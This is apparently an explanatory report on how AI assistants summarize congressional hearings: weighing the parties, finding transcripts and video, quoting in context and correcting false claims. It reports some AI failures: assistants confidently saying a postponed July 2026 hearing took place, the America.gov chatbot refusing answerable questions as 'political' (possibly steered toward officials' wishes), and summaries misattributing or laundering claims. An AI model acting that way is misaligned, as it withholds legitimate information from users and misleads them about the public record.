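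If the majority's members and witnesses speak for two hours of a three-hour hearing and the minority's for one, a summary could give the parties equal space or divide it by speaking time. Dividing it by speaking time would give the minority a third of the summary and preserve any advantage the majority gained by choosing most of the witnesses. Evidence doesn't settle which division is right, because speaking for longer doesn't make either side more correct.

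It is probably better to apply the same test of importance to both parties than to give them equal space. If the minority used its hour to reveal an unpublished audit, the audit belongs near the top of the summary. If the majority spent 40 minutes repeating one complaint, a sentence may be enough, along with a note that many members made it.

Suppose a majority member says that an agency's budget doubled, a minority member says it rose by 12 percent, and the published accounts show 12 percent. If the assistant treated both sides strictly equally, it would report that the members disagreed about the size of the increase. That summary would be faithful to the hearing but would leave the user worse informed than the accounts would. An assistant following the evidence would report both statements and add the published figure. OpenAI's rule on omissions, the order's truth-seeking principle and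 the broadcasters' accuracy criterion all favor the second approach.

Advocates of equal treatment have a stronger point about which statements get checked. An assistant that checked every number from one party and none from the other could make only true corrections and still be unfair. It should check both sides in the same way and report the errors it finds, even if four of the five come from one party. Reporting only one of those four for the sake of symmetry would hide errors the user would want to know about.

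Careful people can still disagree about whether an exaggeration is false, or whether a misleading comparison deserves a correction. In such cases the assistant has less reason to rule on the claim and more reason to give the relevant figures.

### What the rules leave out for hearings

The rules are mostly written for questions about a topic, such as taxes or affirmative action, where the assistant describes a debate in society. A hearing has a fixed list of speakers and a record of what they said. An assistant could balance its summary by party, by witness or by speaking time, and the rules don't specify which. They also don't specify whether an edited official transcript takes precedence over the video, or whether an assistant may present a summary of one clip as a summary of the hearing.

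Vought comes closest to addressing this kind of summary in a footnote, where he suggests that truth-seeking will probably matter more than ideological neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents. An agency that bought a tool to summarize congressional hearings would need both, and the memo gives no guidance on what to do when a truthful correction applies to only one party.

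## Where is the primary record, and how can an assistant reach it?

Several offices publish the primary record of a hearing in pieces, and the process can take two years. On the evening of a House hearing, an assistant can usually find the notice, the witnesses' written testimony and the full video, but almost never an official transcript.

### What appears, and when

The table covers a US House hearing or markup from the first notice onward. Its information on transcript delays comes from GovInfo, the Government Publishing Office (GPO) website for federal documents, and from ProQuest's *Committee Hearings*, a guide to a subscription research service.

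| Record | Who makes it | When it appears | Can a program read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Committee staff | Normally a week or more before | Yes, but a later change can be hard to find |
| Written testimony | The witness | From a day before to a day after | Yes, usually as a PDF |
| Live video | The committee, sometimes C-SPAN | During the event | Only if the assistant can open and process video |
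| Caption transcript | Live captioners or speech recognition software | During the event or within hours | Yes, if the site allows downloads |
| Commercial transcript | Private companies | Often within a day or two | Yes, but often only for subscribers |
| Official transcript | The committee and GPO | Two months to two years after, if at all | Yes, as text or PDF |
| Votes | The committee, or the House Clerk for floor votes | Within 48 hours for a recorded committee vote | Yes |
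| Later corrections and written answers | Witnesses and members | Weeks or months after | Usually only inside the official transcript |

A notice and written testimony both record only what was planned. Witnesses just summarize their written testimony aloud, so an assistant quoting the written text should use "wrote", not "said".

The Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026), the printed record of a subcommittee hearing on December 17, 2025, contains both prepared statements and a transcript of the spoken remarks. In the prepared text, Stephanie Bice, the Oklahoma Republican in the chair, described constituents "using AI tools at work", but the transcript has "using AI tools that work". Either Bice misread the page or the reporter misheard her, and settling which would require the video. The "prepared statement" of Norma Torres, the subcommittee's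 senior Democrat, reproduces false starts from her speech ("they feel--will they feel heard?"), so somebody probably made it from the transcript afterwards.

Video preserves the exact wording, but it can be hard to find or incomplete. Caption transcripts are quick and searchable, but they are least accurate on names. The developer's notes in Josh's *Hearing transcripts*, a design for an AI agent that answers questions about Congress, estimate that good speech recognition gets 5 to 10 percent of words wrong on clean committee audio. At 150 words a minute, the transcript of a three-hour hearing would contain between 1,350 and 2,700 wrong words. Most of these errors would be harmless, but some would be in people's names. For example, an article on Citizen Portal, a site whose articles appear to be based on automatic transcripts, repeatedly refers to a committee chairman, apparently Bryan Steil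 of Wisconsin, as "Bridal Style".

Commercial transcripts are usually better because many name the speakers and mark the time, but coverage is uneven. ProQuest offers transcripts of selected hearings, and FiscalNote's *Congressional Hearing Transcripts* advertises email alerts for customers when a complete transcript is posted. Free transcripts also exist, but they have flaws. For example, Rev's *D.C. Government Hearing* begins mid-sentence and identifies the first speaker only as "Madam Chair".

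### How the official transcript is made

An official reporter takes down the hearing word for word. The committee then prepares the text for publication and may insert material that nobody read aloud or let witnesses review their testimony, according to *GovInfo Congressional Hearings*, a guide to the collection by the data company AI Analytics. GPO typesets the text and publishes it with a digital signature.

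The committee's PDF of the December 2025 hearing has a typesetting stamp dated February 12, 2026, eight weeks after the hearing, which is about as fast as the process gets. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee warns that its official prints can take six months to a year, but it posts video, members' statements and testimony for most hearings in the meantime.

Many hearing transcripts are never published. LibAnswers' *Do you keep transcripts of bill markup proceedings by Congressional committees?* explains that each committee's chair decides which transcripts to publish, and GovInfo holds only what the committees send. The notes for Josh count 1,301 published hearings for 2023 and estimate that committees hold about 3,500 meetings a year, a total that presumably includes markups. On those figures, well over half of all meetings have no official transcript on GovInfo,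 even after the long wait.

The official text can also contain mistakes. The contents page of the December 2025 record lists Joseph Morelle, a New York Democrat, as ranking member of the "Subcommittee on House Administration". No such subcommittee exists, and the membership list a page earlier correctly shows him as ranking member of the full committee.

The printed record adds material submitted after the hearing. All four witnesses in December received further questions in writing, and their answers fill the pages from 78 onward. One set of answers is from Michael Neblo, who testified, and Laura Moses, who did not. An assistant that quoted these answers as something a witness "told the hearing" would be wrong about the occasion and possibly about the person.

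The Congressional Record is the official account of floor proceedings in both chambers, published daily while Congress is in session. Members can add to it afterward, and the House pages use a different typeface for words a member inserted but did not speak. A program that extracts plain text from the PDF will normally lose the typeface, leaving the assistant no way to tell inserted words from spoken ones.

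A recorded vote lists every member's name and position. Because a voice vote lists no names, an assistant cannot say how an individual member voted in one unless that member has said so.

### Where the records are kept

Four collections cover most of Congress:

- The House Committee Repository, run by the Clerk of the House, has notices, testimony and changes to the schedule.
- Congress.gov, run by the Library of Congress, has bills, committee meetings and some video.
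- GovInfo has the official transcripts and the Congressional Record.
- C-SPAN has a large archive of video.

Congress.gov is the obvious place for an assistant to start, but it became harder for assistants to open in 2026. On June 16, traffic from AI bots grew until the site began to crash, and the Library of Congress added a check that visitors are human. *No Longer Scraping By*, from the Congress newsletter First Branch Forecast, reports that the Library's John Rutledge testified to a House subcommittee that traffic then fell by 98 percent. Little of the bot traffic was malicious, and much of it came from people building tools to explain Congress to the public.

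An assistant that opens Congress.gov like an ordinary web page may therefore get nothing. Its developer can instead use the site's API, which lets programs request data directly. The Library launched the API in 2022, and it had handled 1.3 billion requests by September 2025. GPO announced late in 2025 that it was launching a server based on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside data. GovInfo also provides transcripts as plain text, which suits a language model well but leaves out graphics, so the assistant needs the PDF if a witness held up a chart.

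C-SPAN often has the best video coverage, but its terms of use are restrictive and, according to the notes for Josh, no way was found for a program to download its captions. Committees' YouTube channels are easier to use.

Hansard, the official report of Britain's Parliament, covers debates in both houses. It appears within hours and is searchable by speaker. Its editors remove repetition and correct obvious slips, so it is close to verbatim but not exact, and checking a disputed phrase still requires the video. Local council records vary far more. Many councils publish an agenda beforehand and minutes some weeks later, after the council has approved them, and the minutes often list decisions without recording who argued what. A recording, if anyone made one, may be the only primary record of a heated exchange.

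### The postponed hearing of July 2026

Bice's subcommittee had scheduled a hearing for July 1, 2026, titled "Modernizing Public Access to Legislative Data and Information" (Committee on House Administration, *Subcommittee Chair Bice delivers opening remarks at hearing on modernizing public access*). The hearing did not take place. *House chaos scrambles agenda* (Picon, 2026) reported that on June 30, House Republicans failed to agree on a resolution that would have let several large bills advance, and that the House began its July Fourth recess two days early.

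In *When Congress Hallucinates*, Marci Harris (2026) recounts looking for video of the hearing, which she had meant to watch. Harris is a former congressional staffer who runs the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that works on legislative technology. Google's AI answer described the hearing in the past tense, named witnesses and linked to a video, citing Congress.gov, the committee's website and C-SPAN. Harris then asked another leading AI assistant, which had live web access, whether the hearing had taken place, and it confidently said yes.

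These answers all relied on pages from reputable organizations. C-SPAN's automated systems had published a program page titled "Library of Congress Adviser Testifies" the day before. The committee's website still listed the hearing under its original date on July 7, but the link led to an error page.

The Clerk's staff uploaded a postponement notice to the House Committee Repository at 5:02 p.m. on June 30, within hours of the House canceling votes. To see it, Harris had to go through the calendar, click "view more" and notice a new PDF. A small tag appeared on Congress.gov that evening. Congress had followed its own rules and given nine days' notice, but the public still got the wrong answer. Harris concluded that the AI tools had not hallucinated, since they had repeated what the official pages displayed.

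Machines could read the update through the meeting's data file, which had a direct web address, or through the Congress.gov API, which carried the postponement and later a new date. But the file's address was not on the page, so a user would have had to guess the file name from the Clerk's internal conventions. The API requires registered credentials, and by Harris's account neither Google's AI nor C-SPAN's automation was using it. Harris originally wrote that no machine could read the update, and added a correction on July 10 after an objection from Daniel Schuman, who has campaigned for years for Congress to publish its data in structured form.

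Schuman's correction moves some of the responsibility to the AI companies, since Google could easily register for a public API. Harris also argued that no improvement in the models could fix errors of this kind, which seems too strong. The two assistants relied only on calendar entries and material written before July 1. Neither had a working video or a quotation from the testimony, and a careful researcher would have found that odd. The House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *POSTPONED* (2026) also reported that a markup planned for the same day was postponed because the House was in recess. An assistant that checked whether the House was in session would have had good reason to doubt that the hearing took place.

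### A search procedure

The steps below assume that the user has supplied a clip or a post about one.

1. Identify the body, the date and the title. Nameplates, a committee seal or an on-screen caption often give the first, and the speakers' names narrow the search. The date of the post is weak evidence of the date of the event, because people recirculate old clips.
2. Confirm that the event took place. This needs something made during or after it, such as running video, a recorded vote or a news report that quotes the exchange. A calendar entry won't do. Some committee pages have a status line, and the House Appropriations Committee's *Oversight Hearing* (2026) has one reading "Scheduled", but that word does not confirm that anyone met.
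3. Fetch the fullest record available. Soon after a hearing, this is usually the complete video with a caption or commercial transcript, plus the written testimony.
4. Locate the clip inside the record. A run of five or six ordinary words from the clip is the best search term, since software so often gets names wrong. Timestamps then lead to the right point in the video, though they may count from the start of the recording and not from the start of business. In Rev's *Insider Trading Hearing*, the chair calls the committee to order at 14:58.
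5. Read before and after. The minimum is the member's whole turn, including the question that led to the clipped answer. The next few turns matter too, because the other party's reply will be in them. A search for the same subject in the rest of the transcript can find a witness qualifying the answer an hour later.
6. If the best record is missing, fall back in a stated order and tell the user which source the answer rests on.

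To find out what was said at a hearing, an assistant could reasonably look first for the official transcript, then for a preliminary transcript posted by the committee, a commercial transcript, a caption transcript, and news reports that quote the speakers. Partisan accounts come last, preferably from both sides, and an assistant that has only these is describing the accounts rather than the hearing. Written testimony is not in this ranking because it is good evidence of what a witness submitted but not of what the witness said at the hearing.

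The design for Josh ranks official text above preliminary transcripts and puts speech recognition last. It labels each transcript by type so that the agent can tell a user to verify an automatic one before citing it. When an official transcript arrives, the agent is meant to prefer it but keep the automatic version, which is sensible because comparing the two is an easy way to notice what the editors changed. The developer had not yet built the speech recognition, so there are no results to judge it by.

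An exact quotation is the exception to this order. If the user wants to know whether a secretary used a certain word, the full video outranks every transcript, including the official one.

A clip that matches nothing in the full record may come from another hearing, the transcript may be faulty at that point, or the clip may be fake. The assistant should check the video around the likely moment before it suggests that anyone made the clip up.

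### Official pages that argue a side

The majority party controls House and Senate committee websites, and its staff decide what to post. The minority has a separate site, which the main site usually links to at the bottom of the page. On the Committee on House Administration's site, for example, the menu that leads to hearings and markups also lists a "House GOP Job Bank".

The subcommittee eventually held its hearing on legislative data. First Branch Forecast recounts how Charlie Amiot, a government information researcher, tried to follow it online. Amiot wanted a full transcript, but the transcription tool couldn't process the complete video, so Amiot transcribed nine clips from the committee's YouTube channel. All nine showed questions from Bice, the Republican chair. Amiot had to watch the whole hearing to hear Torres, the ranking Democrat. An assistant that relied on those nine clips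 would have cited only official sources and still left out the minority.

Press releases on these sites need the same care. For the December 2025 hearing, the majority published *Top takeaways from subcommittee hearing on future of constituent engagement* (2025), and the first takeaway opens with a question from Bice. The release is useful for the title and the list of witnesses, but the majority chose which points to present as most important, and a summary should attribute that choice to the majority. Releases on the minority's site, which also have a house.gov address, need the same treatment.

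The title of a hearing can take a position. In February 2023 the House Oversight Committee held one whose title ended "Twitter's Role in Suppressing the Biden Laptop Story". The members spent the day arguing about whether Twitter had suppressed the story improperly, and at whose request. An assistant has to give such a title so that the user can find the hearing, but it can attribute the title to the majority and then describe the subject in its own words, for example as Twitter's handling of a 2020 news story about Hunter Biden's laptop.

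### America.gov

The federal government also has an official chatbot, America.gov, which the Trump administration launched on September 29, 2026 to help people find government services and information. It uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. When reporters asked it about the president's claims, its answers contradicted several of them. Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, reported that the chatbot found no evidence in federal sources of fraud that changed the 2020 election result. It also attributed recent warming largely to human emissions.

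The chatbot's answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. It said it could not answer "political questions" when asked again about the 2020 election and when asked whether Trump had been impeached. The impeachment question can be answered from the primary record, since the House voted to impeach him in 2019 and 2021 and published how each member voted.

CNN's fact-checker Daniel Dale tracked the US government chatbot's answers to one question about voter fraud in 2020. On Tuesday it answered "No" with some information. Early on Wednesday it refused to answer, calling the subject "political commentary". Later that day it answered in more detail than before. Leeman's *Trump's AI Chatbot No Longer Refuting All His Wild Claims* (2026) quotes Dale's posts and adds that the chatbot was still contradicting Trump on tariffs, stating that US importers pay them. The Straits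 Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) likewise found that it kept debunking some claims while it was refusing to address others.

The evidence that the White House ordered the refusals is thinner than some headlines suggest, although the timing fits. When Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, tested the site on Wednesday morning, some colleagues got refusals and others were told that Biden had won. The wording of the question sometimes made a difference. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that the causes could be harmless. A question might be so close to what the model treats as too political that chance decides whether it gets an answer, the two underlying models might handle it differently, or the site might be serving stored answers, which it keeps for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an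 AI evaluation foundation, thought chance was possible but said the guardrails could also be steering the answers toward what the president or his party wants. The White House said only that the site would continue to be updated, and the General Services Administration did not immediately respond to a request for details of its guardrails.

An assistant can decide how to use America.gov without knowing which explanation is right. Two people who ask its chatbot the same question on the same morning could get different answers, and neither could see the instructions behind them. If the chatbot cites a federal document, the assistant should open and cite that document. The chatbot's refusal to answer is not evidence that the record is missing.

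## How can an assistant separate what was said from what others made of it?

An assistant that has found the record can still confuse the words someone spoke, the claim those words make, whether the claim is true, and other people's commentary on the exchange. One sentence from a House hearing in January 2026 shows how these differ. A Republican-led subcommittee was examining the FBI's search for whoever planted two pipe bombs in Washington the night before the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. *House Republicans are investigating Jan. 6. NPR fact-checked the first hearing* (Dreisbach, 2026) quotes what Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, said there about the FBI.

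1. The words: Higgins said that "the Biden FBI" had "undercover agents and confidential informants embedded within the rally crowds". The video or a transcript can confirm this.
2. The claim: Higgins made three claims at once. The FBI had undercover agents in the crowds, it had informants there, and Joe Biden was president at the time.
3. The truth: The Justice Department's inspector general found no evidence of undercover FBI employees in the crowds. There were informants, though the FBI had not authorized any of them to break the law. Donald Trump was still president, and his own appointee ran the FBI.
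4. The commentary: Dreisbach writes that Republicans at the hearing sometimes promoted conspiracy theories. This is a reporter's judgment, and a summary that uses it should attribute it to NPR.

Calling Higgins's whole sentence false would be a small error, because there were informants in the crowds. The example also shows that commentary appears outside partisan sites. Even a careful fact-check usually mixes some with evidence an assistant can use.

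### Questions, refusals and lost speakers

Members of Congress often phrase accusations as questions, and an assistant can easily attribute those accusations to the witness. The risk was unusually high on July 29, 2026, when Anthony Fauci, who helped lead the government's response to COVID-19, appeared under subpoena before the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Fauci invoked the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves. *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (Neergaard and Swenson, 2026) reports that he declined to answer more than 100 times.

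Apart from Fauci's opening statement, nearly every claim about the pandemic in the transcript came from a senator. Rand Paul, the committee's Republican chairman, said that Fauci had repeatedly told officials to delete communications. An assistant would be presenting that accusation as a finding if it wrote that the hearing "revealed" such instructions, and it would be inventing testimony if it wrote that Fauci "testified about" them.

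AI summaries already attribute statements to the wrong people fairly often. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 political news articles from the AI features in three web browsers. On average, the article supported 82.8 percent of the sentences in its summary. The researchers also examined 880 sentences by hand and found that wrong attribution was the most common fault, occurring in about 6 percent of all the sentences. Typically, the summary had merged two speakers' statements, turning "A said X" and "B said Y" into "A and B said X and Y". Hearings offer more chances for this error than most news articles, because several members may make similar points in slightly different words.

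Summaries sometimes repeat a claim without saying who made it. Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, call this "claim laundering", as when a model restates something "police said" as fact. They had three small models rewrite about 2,000 news articles, once as a summary and once as a story, and then judge one another's work. Claim laundering was common in both but more common in summaries. Part of that difference comes from the study's design, which excused some changes in stories as the narrator's point of view but none in summaries.

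In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM questions about collections of documents on the US effort to ban TikTok. NotebookLM is a Google tool that cites the passages it relies on. A senator's opinion at a hearing became an uncontested statement about the app's dangers. Other answers hedged with "is seen as" but didn't say who saw it that way. Twelve of the 40 answers contained something the documents didn't support, but only two of NotebookLM's 15 did. Requiring an assistant to cite a passage for every claim may therefore help, although the sample is too small to give a reliable rate and one person did all the coding.

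An assistant should take similar care when summarizing a refusal to answer. President Biden had pardoned Fauci in early 2025, but some Republicans had suggested that prosecutors could still charge him with perjury over anything he said at this hearing. *Fauci Pleads the Fifth at Senate Hearing on COVID* (Popli, 2026) quotes Fauci's explanation that he was following his attorneys' advice and that Paul had an "obvious obsession with calling for my prosecution." A viewer may doubt that explanation, but the refusals don't reveal what Fauci's answers would have been.

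*Fact-check* (2026), a partial check of the hearing on the website of the physician and journalist Céline Gounder, includes an exchange in which Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked Fauci what color he was wearing and what color the carpet was. Fauci invoked the Fifth both times. His lawyers probably had a reason for the blanket refusal. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, argued later in the hearing that a witness cannot testify and also refuse to answer questions, so even one harmless answer might have let the committee argue that Fauci could not refuse the other questions. A faithful summary would say that Fauci declined to answer, give his stated reason, and list the main subjects of the questions.

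### Choosing the verb

The verb that introduces a statement can imply that the statement is true, or that it damaged somebody.

| Verb | What it implies | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| said, asked, wrote | Very little | Nearly always |
| testified | The speaker was a witness | For witnesses, never for members |
| admitted, conceded | The statement is true and hurts the speaker | Only if the record shows both |
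| revealed, pointed out | The statement is true | Only after checking it |
| claimed | The speaker may be wrong | Rarely, and never for one party only |
| destroyed, shredded | Somebody won | Only when quoting a named commentator |

Readers tend to believe what follows such verbs. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) describes earlier research on 137 verbs, in which both people and an older language model tended to treat the reported statement as true.

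Even careful writers choose loaded verbs. Hawley had told Fauci that a pardoned witness has no Fifth Amendment rights, and *Fact-check* says Paul "conceded" at the end of the hearing that this was unsettled. In the exchange it quotes, Paul was replying to Lankford about contempt, and he said there was "another legal question that the courts may have to" decide, without specifying the question. He did raise the effect of the pardon at the hearing, so that interpretation may well be correct, but "said" would have been accurate either way.

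### Exact words that mislead

In 2025 a reporter asked Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, whether the president was planning any White House renovations besides the new ballroom and the Rose Garden patio. She said not to her knowledge, and that the ballroom was his main priority at the moment. Dale's *Democratic leaders misleadingly snip White House press secretary’s ‘main priority’ quote* describes how Democratic leaders used her answer. The House Democratic Caucus posted five seconds of it without the question, and contrasted the ballroom with lowering costs and reopening the government. Hakeem Jeffries, the House minority leader, posted the same clip. Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, quoted the remark about the ballroom and stressed that Leavitt had "actually said" it.

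She had said it, though they all dropped the "But" at the start. She had not said that the ballroom mattered more to Trump than the cost of living, because nobody had asked her about that. Elsewhere in the same briefing, in an answer about visas, she said his "main priority" had always been to put American workers first. An assistant that searched the transcript for "main priority" would have found both answers and seen that each depended on the question she was asked.

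Opponents of President Biden cut his remarks in several other ways. McCarthy (2022), in *‘Cheap fakes’*, describes clips as short as three seconds:

- A Newsmax host aired a clip in which Biden seemed to say that African Americans had doomed the country. He had said it was doomed if it could not make significant progress on racial equity.
- Trump's 2020 campaign posted seven seconds of Biden asking why he was doing this and what his real aim was. He was quoting Pope Francis.
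- The Republican National Committee stopped a clip mid-sentence, as if Biden thought it inappropriate for reporters to ask questions. He was declining to discuss a Supreme Court nomination in front of the retiring justice, and said he would take questions later.
- A Trump political committee used his words "there's no federal solution" in an advertisement about the pandemic. He was answering a Republican governor who had just asked him not to let federal solutions get in the way of the states.

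Anyone could cut a committee hearing in the same ways, though these examples come from other settings. Before quoting a sentence, an assistant should look for a condition attached to it, check whether the speaker is quoting someone else, and find the question or remark that prompted it. If leaving out any of this context would change the sentence's meaning, the summary should include it, even if that makes the quotation longer.

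Even an exact quotation can mislead without its context if the speaker used the wrong words. On September 30, 2025, at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on crime, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, urged everyone to come together and say "Let's stop murders", "Let's stop rapes" and "Let's stop attacking pedophiles". Malashenko (2026), in *Ted Cruz DID Say 'Let's Stop Attacking Pedophiles'*, examined a February 3, 2026 post that quoted only the last phrase in its caption. The video was genuine and the quotation exact. Cruz never corrected himself in the speech, but he was plainly listing crimes to oppose, and his spokesperson later called the phrase "a verbal slip".

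An assistant should quote Cruz's words exactly, because a user who watches the clip will hear them. It can then add that they came at the end of a list of crimes he wanted stopped, and that his office called them a slip. It should also say that he made the remark in September, four months before the post.

An office may explain a factual mistake by saying that the member misspoke. At the January hearing, the chair, Georgia Republican Barry Loudermilk, seemed to say that the request for the National Guard on January 6 came only after someone fired shots in the Capitol. His office told NPR he had probably meant "authorization". The timeline supports this. The Capitol Police chief was asking for troops by 1:49 p.m., an officer shot a rioter at 2:44, and the acting defense secretary authorized the deployment at about 3:04. But Loudermilk also said that the president cannot send the Guard unless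 the legislative branch requests it. The office's explanation doesn't correct that claim, because the president directly controls the Guard in Washington. A summary should report the explanation as something the office said afterward, and apply it only to the sentence it explains.

### A headline and a fact-check from the same hearing

The day after the Fauci hearing, the conservative site NewsBusters published *Fauci Said ‘I Can Explain and Validate Everything that I’ve Done’* (Bannister, 2026), whose full headline ends "But, Then Didn't". Its count of 111 refusals matches the one in a Fox station's report, *Dr. Anthony Fauci invokes Fifth Amendment 111 times* (Viviani and Richardson, 2026). The quotation, however, dates from late 2022, when Fauci was leaving government. The article explains this, but an assistant that read only the headline might report that Fauci promised at the hearing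 to explain everything. The headline also skips the years in between, including Fauci's 2024 testimony to Congress, which Paul himself reminded him of at the hearing.

Sean Hannity's website put the headline "TONY TONGUE-TIED" above *Fauci Takes the Fifth at Rand Paul COVID Hearing* (2026). The article opens by reporting that Fauci attacked Paul as "unhinged", which doesn't fit that headline. If an assistant wrote that Fauci was lost for words, it would be presenting the headline's characterization as something that happened at the hearing.

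*Fact-check* is a much more useful source. For each of five statements, it names the speaker, quotes C-SPAN's caption transcript, and gives the position in the video and the time of day so a reader can find the moment quickly. It then presents the evidence and gives a verdict such as "Overstated" or "Contradicted".

One verdict, "Verified, misframed", shows why the layers are worth keeping apart. Paul said that on February 2, 2020, the day after a call about the origins of the virus, Fauci asked Francis Collins, a senior health official, to delete an email. The email and the request are both real, but the email complained about two World Health Organization officials who Fauci thought were slowing things down. Nothing in it supports the suggestion that he wanted to hide a scientific discussion.

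An assistant can rely on the page's timestamps and linked documents, but it should still present the verdicts as the fact-checker's opinion. All five statements came from Republican senators, and Gounder had advised President Biden's transition team on COVID-19. One "Contradicted" verdict went to Lankford, who was asking whether the committee's approach was consistent with an earlier contempt case. The evidence against him is a Justice Department decision that, according to the same page, was not a binding court ruling. The page also contains a leftover editing note recommending one heading partly because an "answer engine can lift" it, so its author apparently had AI assistants in mind.

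### When a speaker gets the facts wrong

One can reasonably argue that an assistant should report only what people said. The user asked about the hearing, and a correction adds something that didn't happen there. Good corrections also take up a lot of room. The fact-check of the Fauci hearing uses a paragraph or more for each of five statements from nearly three hours of video. The assistant may also be wrong, or check one party more closely than the other.

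The argument for correcting false claims is that many users don't open the sources, so a false claim in the summary may be all they ever learn about the subject. During the proceeding, an opponent can answer a false claim within minutes, but a short summary may leave the answer out. Attribution alone doesn't solve this. "Higgins said that the Biden FBI had agents in the crowd" is a faithful report, but many readers would come away thinking that Biden was president that day.

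On balance, an assistant should correct a statement if it makes a factual claim, is important enough to appear in the summary, and is contradicted by a source that settles the matter. Higgins's claim about Biden easily meets this test, as does Paul's statement that investigators tested 80,000 animals in connection with the Wuhan market. Chinese researchers took 457 samples at the market, and the 80,000 figure refers to samples from 31 provinces.

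By contrast, an assistant should say that Hawley's claim about the pardon is an open legal question. He cited an 1896 Supreme Court decision, but a 1964 ruling extended the privilege to cover prosecution by the states, and Biden's pardon covers only federal crimes. When Troy Nehls, a Texas Republican, called four police officers "Trump haters" at the January hearing, he was mostly giving an opinion, so an assistant need only attribute the remark to him. Dreisbach's reply that one of them had voted for Trump in 2016 is useful context, but it doesn't prove Nehls wrong about how the officer feels now.

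The separate, sourced sentence that carries a correction belongs directly after the statement, with a sign that it comes from outside the hearing. Dreisbach does this with separate headings for the claim and the facts. In a short summary it could look like this:

> Higgins said that the "Biden FBI" had undercover agents in the crowds. (Not from the hearing: Trump was president on January 6, 2021, and the Justice Department's inspector general found no evidence of undercover FBI employees there.)

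If another member corrected the speaker during the hearing, the correction is part of the proceeding and the summary should credit that member. Silently substituting the right fact would misreport the speaker, as in the earlier example of the bridge. Xia and colleagues found a real summary that silently corrected a news article. The article gave the wrong title for Fauci's memoir, and the summary gave the right one without mentioning the mistake.

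### Do models pass on a source's slant?

An assistant may have to rely on partisan accounts when the fuller record is missing. In the browser study, models usually kept a source's slant, though they softened slant more often than they added it. About 28 percent of left-leaning articles and 33 percent of right-leaning ones got a less slanted summary. Nearly 95 percent of neutral articles got a neutral summary.

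When a summary's slant differed from the article's, it tended to shift toward the outlet's side. Among neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9 percent got a right-leaning summary and 1 percent got a left-leaning one. Among those from left-leaning outlets, 6 percent got a left-leaning summary and almost none got a right-leaning one. Some of these shifts are probably scoring errors, because another AI model scored the slant and its scores matched those of human coders only 80 percent of the time. Random errors wouldn't favor the outlet's side so consistently, but real differences between the articles might explain the pattern.

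The softening was also uneven between the parties. Summaries toned down 41 percent of the articles favorable to Republicans but only 23 percent of those hostile to them, while the two rates for Democrats were nearly equal. The researchers think this is at least partly because articles hostile to Republicans tended to consist entirely of criticism, which a summary can hardly omit. Microsoft's Edge browser may itself be biased, since it softened 53 percent of right-leaning articles and 34 percent of left-leaning ones.

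Models tend toward the center even when a user asks for something else. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on summarizing 1,000 articles in four ways: faithfully, from the center, from the left and from the right. When a summary missed its target, it usually came out centrist. Grok 4 was the best at writing right-leaning summaries on request, succeeding 83 percent of the time, while the open models rarely succeeded. A single AI judge did all the scoring in this study too.

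Toning down a reporter's adjectives usually improves a summary, but toning down a speaker's words makes it inaccurate. Xia and colleagues found that summaries reduced the anger in 56 percent of the articles that expressed any. The Associated Press described some of the questions to Fauci as angry and mocking. Writing that senators "raised concerns" would sound neutral but misreport the hearing.

Combining sources from both sides doesn't reliably produce a neutral account. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) tested 13 open models on sets of left, center and right articles about the same events. The summaries gave too much space to partisan content and too little to the center. Telling the models to be fair changed the overall balance of some models' summaries, but hardly affected how positively or negatively the summaries treated particular people. It also led the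 models to mention fewer of the people and organizations in the articles. A summary of a hearing may therefore still give a slanted description of a witness even when the rest of the text looks balanced.

Two studies had less encouraging results on framing in general. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared summaries from 27 models with human-written ones and often found more framing in the models' summaries. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that most of the models tested changed the framing in about 15 percent of their summaries of media interviews and product reviews, and one small model did so in 34.5 percent. Those models are now old. Xia and colleagues compared each summary with its own article, while Pastorino and Moosavi compared it with a human-written summary, so a model could soften an article's slant and still use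 more framing than a human editor would.

Models can also judge the same words differently once they know who said them. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models rated their agreement with 4,800 statements under different author labels, for 192,000 ratings. Agreement fell in all four when the label was "a person from China". For the Chinese model Deepseek Reasoner, agreement with statements on international relations fell by 24 points compared with no label. It once rated an argument for Taiwan's independence at 85 percent when the author was "a person" and at zero when the author was Chinese, reasoning that a Chinese person should not hold that view. The study didn't test American party labels. A similar effect could lead an assistant to discount a claim because of the speaker's party, so it is sensible to check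 a disputed figure without the speaker's name and restore the name in the summary.

It helps if an assistant takes some account of who made a claim. Jhang gave models a short description of a scene and a guess about it, then one new sentence that made the guess more or less likely. The models changed their estimates less when the prompt attributed the new sentence to "someone" than when it presented the sentence as something they had learned. The difference was 2 to 9 percentage points in 13 of 15 test setups. If an assistant drops "Paul said" from its notes on a hearing, it will probably give the claim more weight in the summary, though Jhang's sentences were about everyday scenes, not politics.

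Repetition could lead an assistant to favor a less credible source. Jhang describes a 2026 experiment in which models favored institutions over individuals and social media as sources, but reversed that preference when the less credible source's claim appeared several times. Partisan clips spread by repetition, so an assistant that finds the same caption in ten posts should count them as one source.

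## How should an assistant say what it could not establish?

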